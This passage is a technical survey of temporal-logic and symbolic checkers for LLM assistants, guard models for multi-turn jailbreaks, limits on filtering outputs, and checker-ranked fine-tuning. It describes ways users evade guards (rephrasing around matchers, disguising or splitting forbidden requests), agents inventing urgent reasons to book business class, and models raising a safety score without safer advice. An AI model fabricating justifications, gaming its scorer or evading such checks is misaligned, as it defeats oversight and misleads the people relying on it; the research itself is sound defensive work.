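The developer has to decide in advance how the propositions w and i apply to ambiguous cases. A user may write that their mother takes warfarin, or that they themselves stopped taking it in March. An answer may recommend "an over-the-counter anti-inflammatory", a group that includes ibuprofen. A workable definition of w might be "the user states in this message that they currently take warfarin or a product containing it".

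Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, set four conditions for admitting a proposition into a rule about harmful requests:

- A program can decide it from the conversation so far, without seeing later messages.
- It records an observation and not a verdict.
- It separates at least one pair of similar conversations that differ in safety.
- More than one rule can use it.

The second condition matters most. If i meant "the reply gives dangerous advice", the classifier for i would have to make the whole safety judgment, and the formula would add nothing. Li and colleagues therefore split "harmful assistance" into smaller facts, such as whether the user asks for steps to carry out, whether the reply contains procedural detail, and whether it effectively refuses.

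It also helps to separate what a program can look up from what it has to interpret. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) builds checkers from "extractors" (exact functions that find or count things in a text) and "predicates" (narrow questions for a small language model). For i, an extractor could find every drug name using a table that lists Advil under ibuprofen. The model would then only have to decide whether the sentence advises the user to take the drug.

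A program can check some propositions without interpreting prose. Many assistants act through tool calls, which are structured commands to other software, such as an order to refund a customer. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, base their rules on exact tests of which tool the assistant used, what values it passed and how often it has used the tool before.

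Time is another fact that software can record better than a model can infer. *Before You Continue* (2026) tests rules that depend on a clock, such as one allowing a patient clear fluids only until two hours before arriving for sedation. When asked only how much time had passed, the 13 models tested were right in 85.0% of cases overall, and a right answer did not always lead to safe advice. Most chatbots do not attach times to messages, but a developer who did so could calculate the interval exactly and give the checker a proposition such as "less than two hours remain".

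### Writing and evaluating the formula

The warfarin rule, G(w → G ¬i), looks forward from the disclosure. Developers of monitors often prefer past-time LTL, whose operators look back. With O for "once", meaning now or at some earlier turn, the same rule becomes

G(i → ¬O w).

Whenever an answer recommends ibuprofen, the user must not have mentioned warfarin up to that point. The two formulas accept exactly the same conversations, but the second makes it clear that the verdict on each answer depends only on text that already exists. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system called TemporalGuard that works this way. It treats a conversation as a sequence of events, maps the messages to propositions and checks past-time rules over them. The survey calls this kind of monitoring the most immediately deployable material it covers.

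A program can evaluate the formula with an automaton, as a shield does, or by progression, which rewrites the formula after every turn into a statement of what the rest of the conversation must satisfy. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use progression. For the warfarin rule it runs as follows:

| What has just happened | What the rest of the conversation must satisfy |
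|---|---|
| Nobody has mentioned warfarin | G(w → G ¬i), unchanged |
| The user mentions warfarin; the answer does not recommend ibuprofen | G ¬i |
| A later answer recommends ibuprofen | false: the conversation has broken the rule |

The remaining formula is short enough for a person to read, and developers can add or drop a rule without rebuilding an automaton. At each turn the verdict is "violated", "satisfied" or "not decided yet". The warfarin rule stays undecided as long as a conversation obeys it, because the next answer could always break it.

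### Rules that suit the method and rules that resist it

Temporal logic suits rules about the order of steps, required actions and forbidden combinations:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Do not ship the product until payment is confirmed | ¬ship W paid |
| Any answer recommending ibuprofen warns about stomach bleeding | G(i → warning) |
| If a valid invoice arrives, it must eventually be paid | G(invoice → F paid) |
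| Do not recommend drug y to someone who takes drug x | G(takes(x) → G ¬recommends(y)), for each listed pair |

W ("weak until") means that the left side holds until the right side becomes true, or forever if the right side never does. The first and third rules come from Alamdari and colleagues.

In the last row, the formula is a template for a table of drug interactions. The program has to keep each pair separate, or disclosing warfarin use would also ban drugs that are dangerous only in combination with some other drug. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in travel booking, where the assistant must check the distance before it books. A check for Toronto to Chicago must not count as a check for Toronto to Montreal, so its propositions name both cities.

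"Do not manipulate" is much harder to write as a rule that a program can check. "You'll regret it if you wait" may be an honest warning about chest pain or pressure to buy something, depending on the facts and the speaker's purpose. A developer can list typical signs of manipulation, such as an invented deadline, but an assistant could avoid all of them and still manipulate people.

"Be fair" fails for another reason. A formula evaluated on one conversation at a time can't detect unfairness that shows only when two conversations are compared. For example, if two job applicants with the same record ask for advice, the assistant could encourage one and discourage the other, and each conversation may look acceptable alone.

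Basic temporal logic cannot express proportions either. *SoK* gives the example of limiting the false-alarm rate over a rolling window, which needs a richer language with arithmetic. The rule "Decline fewer than 2% of harmless questions" also limits a proportion, so a developer who wants to limit over-refusal has to measure it outside the formula.

### Exceptions and conflicts

Suppose the ban on ibuprofen should end when the user says they have stopped taking warfarin. Call that proposition s. Past-time logic has an operator S, "since", and the rule becomes

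G(i → ¬(¬s S w)).

The part in brackets is true if the user has mentioned warfarin and has not since said they stopped taking it. The logic is easy, but the program now has to check the text for a third proposition, s. If it mistook "I stopped taking it for a day" for s, it would lift the ban while the ban was still needed.

An exception also gives agents a reason to claim that it applies. The travel manual that Anand and colleagues used allows business class only when there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. In their records, agents often made up an urgent reason and then tried to book business class. A checker that accepts any stated reason would approve those bookings, so the proposition has to refer to evidence, such as a message from the traveller.

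Two sensible rules can also conflict. A clinic might add the rule "every answer about fever must name ibuprofen as an option", or G(f → i). Many conversations satisfy both this and the warfarin rule, so a program that only looks for one such conversation will miss the conflict. But if a user who has mentioned warfarin asks about a fever, every possible answer breaks one of the rules. To find such cases, the program has to assume that the user may say anything and search for a point in the conversation where no answer is permitted, as in the game that produces a shield. A person must then decide which rule takes priority. Here the clinic would presumably limit the fever rule to people who have not mentioned warfarin: G((f ∧ ¬O w) → i).

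Xiao and colleagues check their library of rules for conflicts before using it. They also divide each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the assistant. In their refund example, the assumption is that another service supplies valid information about the refunds the assistant may authorise, and the guarantee is that the assistant stays within those limits. The monitor reports a failed assumption separately from a violation by the assistant. For the warfarin rule, a natural assumption would be that users report their medicines truthfully, though no program could test that from the conversation.

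### Translating a written policy automatically

A company's written policy may run to hundreds of sentences. Translating it by hand is slow, and Anand and colleagues cite studies in which even experts found such translation difficult, so researchers use language models for it. *NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) reported more than 95% accuracy at turning English into temporal logic after further training on each test domain. At exactly 95%, a policy of 50 sentences would still yield two or three wrong formulas on average. A wrong formula can look plausible. For example, omitting the inner G of the warfarin rule changes only one character but ends the ban after a single turn.

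Cohen and Peled (2024), in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, use a language model to write first the past-time formula and then the monitoring program, and some of their prompts ask it to validate its own output. Anand and colleagues use separate models for writing and testing. One model translates the manual into formulas, while another reads the same manual, invents sequences of events and marks each as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares the formulas' results with those marks and returns the disagreements, and a third model resolves any that the first two cannot. The loop ends when all the results agree or the maximum number of rounds is reached. They describe agreement as some evidence, but not proof, that the translation is faithful. If both models misread a clause in the same way, the tests don't expose the error.

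SCOPE translates the policy into a Python program instead of temporal logic. The program calls the extractors and predicates, and it can count, loop and skip a check unless an earlier result requires it. The search for this program starts with a single predicate containing the entire policy. In each of up to eight rounds, strong models trace errors to a predicate or to the code, revise it, and write new cases on which the program and the policy are likely to disagree. A teacher model labels each new case without seeing the intended answer, and SCOPE keeps the case only if the label matches that answer.

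Mazza and Levi tested this on four tasks. The first was to audit an automated critic of fitness-coaching messages. The second was to decide whether a support assistant had handed over to a human exactly when the policy required it, which was once a customer had raised the same unresolved problem three times. The third was to check a research plan at the end of a very long record, and the fourth was to identify which tiles on a financial dashboard a user meant.

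| Task | Small model, whole policy in the prompt | Same small model, SCOPE program | GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Handing over to a human | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Research plan | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Dashboard tiles | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The figures are accuracy, except in the last row, which measures the overlap between the chosen and the correct tiles. The small model was GPT-5.4 nano. Splitting the policy brought it close to a far more expensive model on two tasks, but the small model still got 13% to 18% of cases wrong on the first three tasks. Stronger models gained less. On the coaching task with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the search ended with one predicate, so the best program it found did not split the policy.

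The SCOPE programs were also more consistent. Over five repeated runs on the dashboard task, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 37% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26%, compared with 5% to 7% for SCOPE programs run by two open models. This is useful in a rule checker, which should give the same text the same verdict every time. But a consistent verdict can still be wrong, and SCOPE has no formal verifier. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that correctness depends on how the teacher model interprets the policy.

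### Reading the propositions

Alamdari and colleagues compared two ways of checking rules against records of agents delivering packages, cooking and doing science experiments in simulated worlds. In one, a language model judged the complete record against rules in plain English. In the other, a model only labelled the propositions at each step, and a program evaluated the formula. Small models used as labellers matched or beat the strongest models used as judges. In controlled tests, language models became less accurate at temporal reasoning as the relevant events moved further apart and as the numbers of rules and propositions grew.

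They also prove that if the labeller is perfect, a verdict of "violated" means that no continuation of the conversation could satisfy the rule. The proofs behind shields also assume that the labels are correct.

SpecGuard applies the same division of labour to attempts to draw harmful help out of an assistant over several turns. It uses 15 propositions: two about the history, six about the user's message and seven about the reply. Ten LTLf formulas describe forbidden patterns, four within a single turn and six across two neighbouring turns. One of them, in simplified form, is

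F(harmful aim ∧ X(request to continue ∧ substantive help ∧ ¬refusal)),

where X means "at the next turn". It matches if the user states a harmful aim and, one turn later, asks the assistant to go on and gets real help. Every formula requires evidence from the reply, so a harmful question alone never raises an alarm.

SpecGuard does its grounding with 52 fixed text matchers and six more that connect pieces of evidence. It uses no neural network and takes about 14 milliseconds per turn on a laptop processor. Li and colleagues ran it on 10,075 conversations from three test sets. The F1 score in the table ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of violations found with the share of alarms that are correct.

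| Test set | F1 | Best F1 among four other guard models | Violations found | False alarms on harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.981 | 0.759 | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 0.942 | 0.652 | 96.9% | 10.7% |
| SafeMTData, English | 0.939 | 0.717 | 90.7% | 3.6% |

The comparison favors SpecGuard because the other models classified each exchange without its history. Those models also raised fewer false alarms on the English SafeDialBench. Li and colleagues tested the logic more fairly by keeping the labels fixed and switching off the six rules that span two turns. Restoring those rules caught 184 more attacks on SafeMTData and raised five more false alarms, but it caught only 25 more attacks in the Chinese conversations. So temporal rules help even when the labels are good, but how much they help depends on how far the attacks spread over the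 conversation.

People who know a fixed matcher's patterns can avoid them by rephrasing, and Li and colleagues concede that publishing the rules could help them do so. Their proofs also do not cover wrong labels. The results on fixed test sets are therefore weak evidence of how SpecGuard would perform against someone trying to evade it.

*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) keeps uncertain labels as probabilities. It judges one text at a time, using separate classifiers to estimate the probability of each risk category, such as "self-harm", and of the overall label "unsafe". Logical rules then connect these labels, for example "self-harm implies unsafe". Each rule has a weight, so a combination of labels that breaks the rule becomes less likely but is not ruled out.

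The program considers every combination μ of true and false labels and gives it the score

F(μ) = ∏ᵢ P(μᵢ) · exp(Σⱼ wⱼ · [μ satisfies rule j]).

The first factor is the product of the classifiers' probabilities for the individual labels. The second raises the score for each rule that holds, by an amount set by that rule's weight wⱼ. The final probability of "unsafe" is the total score of the combinations in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the total score of all combinations.

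As a made-up example, take a classifier that gives "self-harm" 0.8 and "unsafe" only 0.4, and a rule "self-harm implies unsafe" with weight 2, which multiplies the score by e² ≈ 7.39 when the rule holds:

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Classifiers' product | Rule holds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.32 | yes | 2.36 |
| true | false | 0.48 | no | 0.48 |
| false | true | 0.08 | yes | 0.59 |
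| false | false | 0.12 | yes | 0.89 |

The combinations with "unsafe" true add up to 2.96 out of 4.32, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.40 to 0.68. The rule corrected an inconsistency between two classifiers, but it could not have helped if both had missed the danger.

With n labels there are 2ⁿ combinations, about a million for 20 labels, so Kang and Li also group related categories and reason about one group at a time. They report beating LlamaGuard, a guard model from Meta, by 30.2% on a set of toxic chats and by 59.5% on prompts written to get past safety measures. Developers can add a risk category by editing the rules. But the rules relate categories within a single text and can't express the order of events, so they can't handle the warfarin rule unless a classifier reads the whole conversation at once.

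### What small errors do to a verdict

If a checker for the warfarin rule reads each proposition correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that all 20 readings in a ten-turn conversation are right is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. Almost one conversation in five would then contain at least one wrong label. Reducing that to one in 20 would take about 99.74% accuracy per reading. With 15 propositions, as in SpecGuard, 99% accuracy would leave only 22% of ten-turn conversations free of errors.

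If the checker mislabels an answer as recommending ibuprofen, the verdict changes only if the user has mentioned warfarin. A false positive for w is worse because it carries over to later turns. At a false-positive rate of 1% per turn, 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%, of users who never mention warfarin would be treated as warfarin patients by the end of ten turns. If the checker misses the only message in which a real patient mentions warfarin, the ban on ibuprofen never starts.

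Assuming that errors are independent is also optimistic, because a classifier that does not recognise "Coumadin" will miss it every time. Errors then occur in fewer conversations, but repeating the check does not remove them, and the people affected may be unprotected throughout.

Rare violations cause a second difficulty. Suppose one answer in 1,000 breaks the rule, and the checker catches 95% of violations and raises a false alarm on 2% of acceptable answers. Out of 100,000 answers:

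| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Obeys the rule | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are correct, or about 4.5%. The share is low because acceptable answers are so common that the 2% that are wrongly flagged outnumber all the violations, not because the checker is bad. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

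This effect doesn't show in published scores, because test sets have a far higher share of violations than ordinary use does. In both SafeDialBench sets, 55% of the conversations are violations. If only one conversation in 1,000 were a violation, then at SpecGuard's own rates about 3.4% of its alarms would be correct in Chinese and 0.9% in English.

Whether that matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the assistant just writes a second draft, false alarms use a little extra computing time. If the alarm blocks the answer, users lose about 2% of good answers. A second checker with the same error rates, used only on flagged answers, would raise the share of correct alarms to 69% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two language models asked the same question will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

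### Theoretical limits on checking meaning

Better classifiers reduce these errors, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no checker of outputs can be complete. They call the attempt to forbid meanings, rather than particular strings, semantic censorship. One of their arguments uses a result from computability theory that no program can decide, for every possible piece of code, whether the code will do something forbidden when run. So if a model can write arbitrary code, no checker can be right about all of its outputs.

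They also argue that a user who wants the forbidden content could have a capable, instruction-following model disguise it in a form that the user can decode but the checker cannot. The user could also request harmless pieces separately and assemble them afterwards, so that no single answer breaks any rule.

These arguments apply when the model is capable, its output is open-ended and the user is trying to defeat the checker. They don't rule out a checker that is right most of the time, or one that rejects any text it cannot interpret and so rejects some harmless text too. A developer can also restrict the assistant to a fixed set of approved answers, which avoids the problem but makes the assistant far less useful. Glukhov and colleagues suggest treating misuse as a computer security problem, where controlling who has access matters as much as inspecting the content.

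Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Using assumptions from cryptography, they show that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The filter has less computing time than the model, so a prompt can contain something that only the model has time to work out. They also describe a setting in which filtering the outputs is computationally intractable. They conclude that an external filter cannot guarantee safety and that judgement has to be part of the model.

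The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that every model is like this or that ordinary users would come across such prompts. It also doesn't apply in the same way to a filter with as much computing time as the model, though running one would roughly double the computing time for every answer.

Both arguments mostly don't apply to the warfarin rule, because it protects the person who is asking. A patient has no reason to disguise a request for a painkiller or to extract dangerous advice in pieces. The rule can still fail on an unfamiliar brand name or an ambiguous sentence, but developers can reduce such errors with better tables, definitions and classifiers. Both arguments apply fully to a rule that withholds dangerous knowledge from someone determined to get it.

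## Instruction tuning on answers ranked by a symbolic checker

A checker that misjudges some answers can still be useful for training, because each error spoils only one example among thousands. The simplest way to combine a checker with instruction tuning is to have the language model write several answers to each prompt, score them with the checker, and train the model on the scored answers. Because the checker only sorts finished texts, it can be any program. Unlike the logic term in the training loss, it doesn't have to pass a gradient back to the model.

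Developers can use the scores in two ways. They can keep the best answers and use them for ordinary instruction tuning, so that the model learns to imitate answers that passed. Or they can pair a better answer y⁺ with a worse answer y⁻ and use DPO, whose loss for one pair is

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

π_ref is a copy of the model π, frozen before DPO began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β scales the bracket. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, then with β = 0.2 the loss falls to about 0.56. The loss also falls if both answers become less likely, as long as the probability of the worse one falls by a larger factor.

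Suppose a patient on warfarin asks about a sore knee, and three of the model's eight answers recommend ibuprofen. Pairing each of the five acceptable answers with each of those three gives 15 training pairs. The checker cannot rank the five among themselves, so a refusal counts as much as sensible advice about ice packs. And if the model recommends ibuprofen in only one answer out of 1,000, about 99.2% of prompts will give no pairs, because all eight answers will pass. A single yes-or-no rule is therefore a poor source of training pairs, and researchers have used either many rules at once or a graded score.

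### Driving plans and a model checker

The first clear case came from the University of Texas at Austin. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, to write better instructions for a self-driving car. Their procedure had five steps:

1. The model receives a prompt such as "Steps for turn right at the traffic light" and writes a numbered list. Sampling gives several lists for each task.
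2. A second prompt asks the model to rephrase each list using ten fixed observations, such as "car from left" and "stop sign", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.
3. A parser turns the rephrased list into an automaton with one state for each step.
4. A program combines this automaton with another that describes the road, including how the lights change and when cars and pedestrians can appear. NuSMV, a model checker, then examines every possible run of the combination and reports which of 15 LTL specifications hold in all of them.
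5. For any two lists written for the same task, the one that satisfies more specifications becomes the better answer in a DPO pair.

One specification was G((car from left ∨ pedestrian at right) → ¬turn right), where ∨ means "or". Before tuning, the model's plan for a right turn was to look left for cars, check for pedestrians on the right, and then turn. NuSMV found a run in which the light goes back to red and a car arrives from the left while the driver is checking for pedestrians. The plan doesn't include a second look left, so the driver turns into the car's path. After tuning, the model put both checks into the same step as the turn, and that plan satisfied every specification. Yang and colleagues argue that a person reviewing the first plan would probably have missed the fault.

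Yang and colleagues trained on about 3,000 pairs. The share of the 15 specifications that the plans satisfied rose from 60% to 90%, both for tasks in the training data and for validation tasks that the model had not trained on, though the paper does not give the number of tasks in either group. Because the specifications stayed the same, the result is evidence that the training carries over to new manoeuvres, but it does not show whether the training would carry over to new rules. They expected some overfitting and considered it acceptable in a model meant for one job.

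They also ran the plans in Carla, a driving simulator, and checked the recorded runs against the first five specifications. All five held more often after tuning. The simulation was a useful additional test because NuSMV's results are only as accurate as the automaton that models the road, and the simulator did not depend on that automaton.

The number of satisfied specifications is a crude measure of safety, though. Only three of the 15 require the car to move, so a plan to stop and stay stopped would satisfy the other 12, or 80%, a higher share than the untuned model's plans satisfied. Only those three rules keep the training from favouring a parked car, and a chat assistant would need similar rules against over-refusal. Every breach also counts the same, so a plan that breaks one rule by driving into a pedestrian ranks above a plan that breaks two minor rules.

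The published example of a left turn shows another weakness. The untuned model told the driver to wait for the green arrow, wait for oncoming traffic to clear, and then turn. The tuned model told the driver to turn if the arrow is green and stop if it isn't. The tuned model's plan passed all 15 specifications even though it omitted the advice to watch for oncoming cars. The untuned model's plan failed, presumably because the arrow can change while the driver waits for traffic, and the plan doesn't tell the driver to check it again. No specification requires a driver with a green arrow to look out for a car running a red light, so the training did not reward keeping the advice about oncoming cars.

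Some of the rise from 60% to 90% may also come from wording that the software reads more reliably, rather than from safer plans. If the second prompt or the parser misreads a step, the automaton can break a rule that the original text respected. Easier translation was one of Yang and colleagues' aims for the training.

Open conversation is much harder to check in this way. A driving plan describes in advance what the driver will do in each situation, so NuSMV can examine every run. A chat answer is a single event, and the rest of the conversation depends on the user. Driving plans can also be reduced to ten observations and four actions without losing much, and a few small automata describe the junctions. Advice about a sore knee has no comparable translation. A program would have to reduce it to a few propositions, and training would not account for whatever they left out.

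The proof also applies only to the plan that NuSMV examined, so a developer who wanted the guarantee would have to check every new plan before the car used it.

### Robot plans with the rules in the prompt

In the driving work, the specifications were fixed and the model never saw them. *SafeNet* (Wang, Fan and colleagues) later put a different set of rules into each prompt and trained models to produce a plan that obeyed them. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical quantities to LTL. For example, a robot might have to stay inside the map, avoid an obstacle, and reach the goal between steps 8 and 10 but not before.

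A formula in this logic can return a number as well as a verdict. For "x stays below 3 from step 0 to step 7", the number is the smallest value of 3 − x over those steps, and a negative number means the constraint was violated. SafeNet's checker splits the specification at each "and", scores the parts separately and adds up the scores. A violated part gets a fixed low score. Plans that satisfy every part all get the maximum score, so the checker ranks them equally.

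Wang and colleagues used the checker first to select examples for instruction tuning and then to rank pairs for DPO. In the route-planning task, a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote candidate routes for 2,048 problems. The checker removed the routes that broke a rule, which left 752 examples for instruction tuning. For DPO, the researchers collected good and bad routes from several models, altered some of them at random and built more than 750,000 pairs.

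They tested each model on 512 problems kept out of training. The table gives the share for which the model produced a valid plan that obeyed every rule. The route-planning rows are for the smallest maps, seven to nine cells wide.

| Task | Model | Before tuning | After instruction tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | Mistral 7B | 1.2% | 88.7% | 91.6% |
| Route planning | Mistral 7B | 1.2% | 67.4% | 85.7% |
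| Route planning | Mistral Small | 7.2% | 72.1% | 90.6% |
| Route planning | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 71.1% | 88.1% |
| Route planning | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.8% | 43.9% | 47.5% |

Instruction tuning on approved answers produced most of the gain. On the block task, much of that gain had little to do with safety. Before tuning, 475 of the 512 answers were invalid because the model used the wrong format, left out a block or used one twice. Only 31 answers were valid but unsafe, and that number rose to 56 after instruction tuning.

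DPO's effect is easier to see in the routes. After instruction tuning had taught Mistral 7B the format, DPO cut its unsafe routes from 88 to 37. Ranked pairs seem to help here because they include examples of what to avoid. The smallest model gained only 3.5 points from DPO, so ranked pairs may not help a model that cannot yet solve the problem.

On larger maps with more obstacles, Mistral 7B produced a safe plan for only 65.2% of the medium problems and 55.9% of the large ones, even though the training maps covered the same range of sizes. An ordinary search program can solve grids this small exactly, so the experiment is useful as a test of the training method, not as a practical way to steer a robot. One encouraging result is that the model learned to follow rules given in the prompt, including combinations that were not in the training data.

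### A clinical model trained on a medical knowledge graph

The study closest to the warfarin problem is *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (Abdullah, Cambria and Živković, August 2026), which trained Mistral 7B to give medical recommendations in free text. Its checker relies on a knowledge graph, a network of facts whose nodes are things such as drugs, diseases and laboratory values, and whose links are relations such as "interacts with". The graph has 847,392 nodes and combines several medical databases, including DrugBank, a large drug reference.

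For each of 1,750 training scenarios, the model writes eight candidate answers. One program finds the medical terms in an answer, drops those that the answer negates, and matches the rest to nodes in the graph. A second program then computes the score

s = S_hom · σ(S_path) · (1 − P_int)

from three quantities:

- S_hom measures how well the answer respects normal ranges in the body, such as the safe range for potassium in the blood. It is an average of fixed functions that fall gradually as a value leaves its range.
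- S_path measures how plausible the connections between the terms are. A graph neural network, which learns a list of numbers for each node from the node's neighbours, scores chains of up to three links between every two terms. The function σ then brings the result to between 0 and 1.
- P_int is the severity of the worst interaction between any two drugs in the answer, from 0 for none to 1 for the most severe.

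For example, a hypothetical answer that recommends ibuprofen together with warfarin might have S_hom = 0.95, σ(S_path) = 0.9 and P_int = 0.8, which gives a score of 0.95 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.17. Averaging the three factors would give 0.68, because the two high factors would offset the low one that reflects the danger. A model trained with the average scored 86.2% on the researchers' main safety measure, compared with 90.8% for one trained with the product.

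As published, the formula compares only the drugs that the answer names, so it can miss violations of the warfarin rule. If a patient mentions warfarin and the model replies "take ibuprofen", the answer contains one drug, so there is no pair to penalise. The formula also leaves out earlier turns of the conversation. Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not represent time, and give the waiting period after stopping an anticoagulant as an example of what it misses.

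For each scenario, the program selects one better and one worse answer, and training uses ORPO. ORPO combines the ordinary instruction-tuning loss on the better answer with a term that raises its odds relative to those of the worse one, and needs no frozen copy of the model. The weight on the second term grows each round, and a small third term ties the model to the graph. After each round, the updated model writes eight new answers to every scenario, and the process repeats, for five rounds in all. The average score gap between the better and worse answers shrank from 0.42 in the first round to 0.22 in the last, as obvious mistakes disappeared and subtler ones remained.

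The researchers tested the result on 500 further scenarios:

| Method | Medical accuracy | Clinical safety score | Passed the rule engine | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 61.2% | 58.4% | 54.6% | 23.7% |
| ORPO on human preferences | 70.1% | 69.5% | 65.2% | 14.1% |
| Rule engine at run time | 68.3% | 76.1% | 82.4% | 9.8% |
| Self-correction at run time | 68.8% | 79.4% | 83.7% | Not measured |
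| GPT-4 with five examples | 79.1% | 80.6% | 78.2% | Not measured |
| ORPO on graph scores, five rounds | 75.2% | 90.8% | 86.4% | 5.1% |

Medical accuracy is the share of correct answers on existing medical tests, which are mostly multiple choice. The clinical safety score is the share of answers for which s exceeds 0.85. The rule engine is a separate program that checks for listed contraindications and values outside fixed limits. A hallucination here is a statement that physicians judged physiologically impossible without knowing which method had produced the answer.

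On these figures, the model became both safer and more accurate. Its accuracy was 5.1 points higher than with ORPO on human preferences, though still below that of GPT-4, an old model by 2026. But accuracy on a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether the model's longer recommendations, where the safety training acts, are complete or useful.

### How well the clinical result holds up

The main result, 90.8%, comes from s, the same scorer that chose the training pairs. After five rounds of training to score well on s, the model should do so whether or not its advice improved. The researchers acknowledge this circularity and offer the rule engine and the physicians as independent evidence.

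The gain over ORPO on human preferences is 21.2 points when measured by the rule engine and 21.3 when measured by the graph network. The two programs share no parameters or training signal, but they may share data. The rule engine is called "DrugBank-Rule", and DrugBank is also one of the graph's sources. If DrugBank omits an interaction, both programs could miss it. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the model learned more than the quirks of one neural network, but weaker evidence that it learned to avoid every dangerous combination.

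The physicians' ratings do not depend on either program. Five physicians rated 600 answers, 100 for each of six methods, with three physicians per answer. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval is 2.2% to 11.3% for the 5.1% rate and roughly 9% to 22% for the 14.1% rate, so the two overlap slightly. An improvement over ORPO on human preferences is likely, but its size is uncertain, and the difference from the run-time rule engine's 9.8% could easily be chance. A statement can also be physiologically possible but dangerous, as "Take ibuprofen for the pain" can be for some patients.

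The study also compared training with correction at run time, in which an instruction-tuned model writes an answer, the rule engine checks it, and the model tries again up to three times if the engine finds a fault. The trained model beat this pipeline by 11.4 points on the clinical safety score, but by only 2.7 points on the rule engine's verdicts. Most of the apparent advantage of training therefore depends on the circular measure.

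The pipeline's 83.7% on those verdicts is also odd. The engine that graded the answers had already checked them, so the remaining 16.3% must be answers that it flagged but the pipeline released anyway after the last attempt. Withholding them would have eliminated failures on this measure but increased refusals. The researchers did not test the natural combination, a trained model whose answers the engine also checks, but they name it as their next priority.

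Several ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced one part of the method, bear on whether logic is doing the work:

| Version | Clinical safety score | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Without the term for normal ranges | 82.1% | 8.7% to 9.4% |
| A simpler graph scorer | 81.6% | 8.9% |
| One round of pairs instead of five | 79.3% | 9.8% |
| A purely rule-based scorer | 77.4% | 10.2% |
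| Without the graph scorer | 74.6% | 12.4% |

The version with a purely rule-based scorer is closest to "logic-based" in the strict sense, but it recovers only a small part of the gain. This may be because the rules cover too few dangers, or because the result is graded by the learned scorer, which favours a model trained on its rankings. A rule-engine score for this version would help distinguish these explanations, but the study does not report one. The successful method is a hybrid that uses explicit normal ranges and interaction severities, with a neural network to assess the rest. No one has proved that an answer with a high score is safe.

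Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.85 by comparing scores with clinicians' judgements of 200 answers, and they report a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.91. Their calibration table sorts the same answers into ten equal groups by score. The seven lowest groups each average 0.81 or less, yet clinicians judged 46.5% of the answers in them safe. A cut-off at 0.85 would then reject many answers that clinicians judged safe, and kappa would be only about 0.4. Two other rows give safety scores of 86.9% and 84.3% for a scorer with the ranges and interactions but no path term, without explaining the difference.

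The choice of comparisons also limits the conclusion. The human-preference baseline was trained on 5,000 pairs from elsewhere, while the new method was trained on scenarios from the same collection as the test. Training on those scenarios does not fully explain the new method's advantage, since plain instruction tuning on them reached a safety score of only 71.8%. But the study does not include a comparison with PPO-based RLHF at the same scale, because the researchers say no public clinical reward model of this size exists. Without that comparison, the study cannot establish that using the graph to rank pairs works better than using it to compute a reward directly.

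The scenarios are all synthetic, written by experts from textbook patterns, and a quarter concern drug interactions. The researchers did not test real medical notes, which are longer and messier. When they added abbreviations, gaps and reordered sections to the test scenarios, the safety score fell to 84.2%. In a separate test, they made the program ignore negation in 10% of cases, so that "denies taking metformin" counted as taking it. This lowered the score by 4.4 points, compared with 3.7 points when they linked 10% of terms to the wrong node. In this method, grounding errors do harm during training, because they turn good answers into bad examples.

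Abdullah and colleagues also warn that a model can raise its score without giving safer advice, for instance by naming a class of drugs instead of a particular drug. When a new interaction becomes known, the method requires retraining both the graph network and the language model, which takes about 43 GPU-hours, whereas a run-time rule engine needs only one new table entry.

### Later tuning can undo the safety

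Developers usually tune a model further after safety training. A hospital might take a model that has learned the warfarin rule and tune it again on the hospital's own letters and forms. This second round can weaken the effects of the safety training, even if none of the new examples is harmful.

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on models that already had ordinary safety training. They tuned the models on 10,000 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used sets of harmless instructions and answers, and then gave them the harmful requests from the DirectHarm4 test. The table gives the share of those requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered harmfully, as judged by Meta's Llama Guard.

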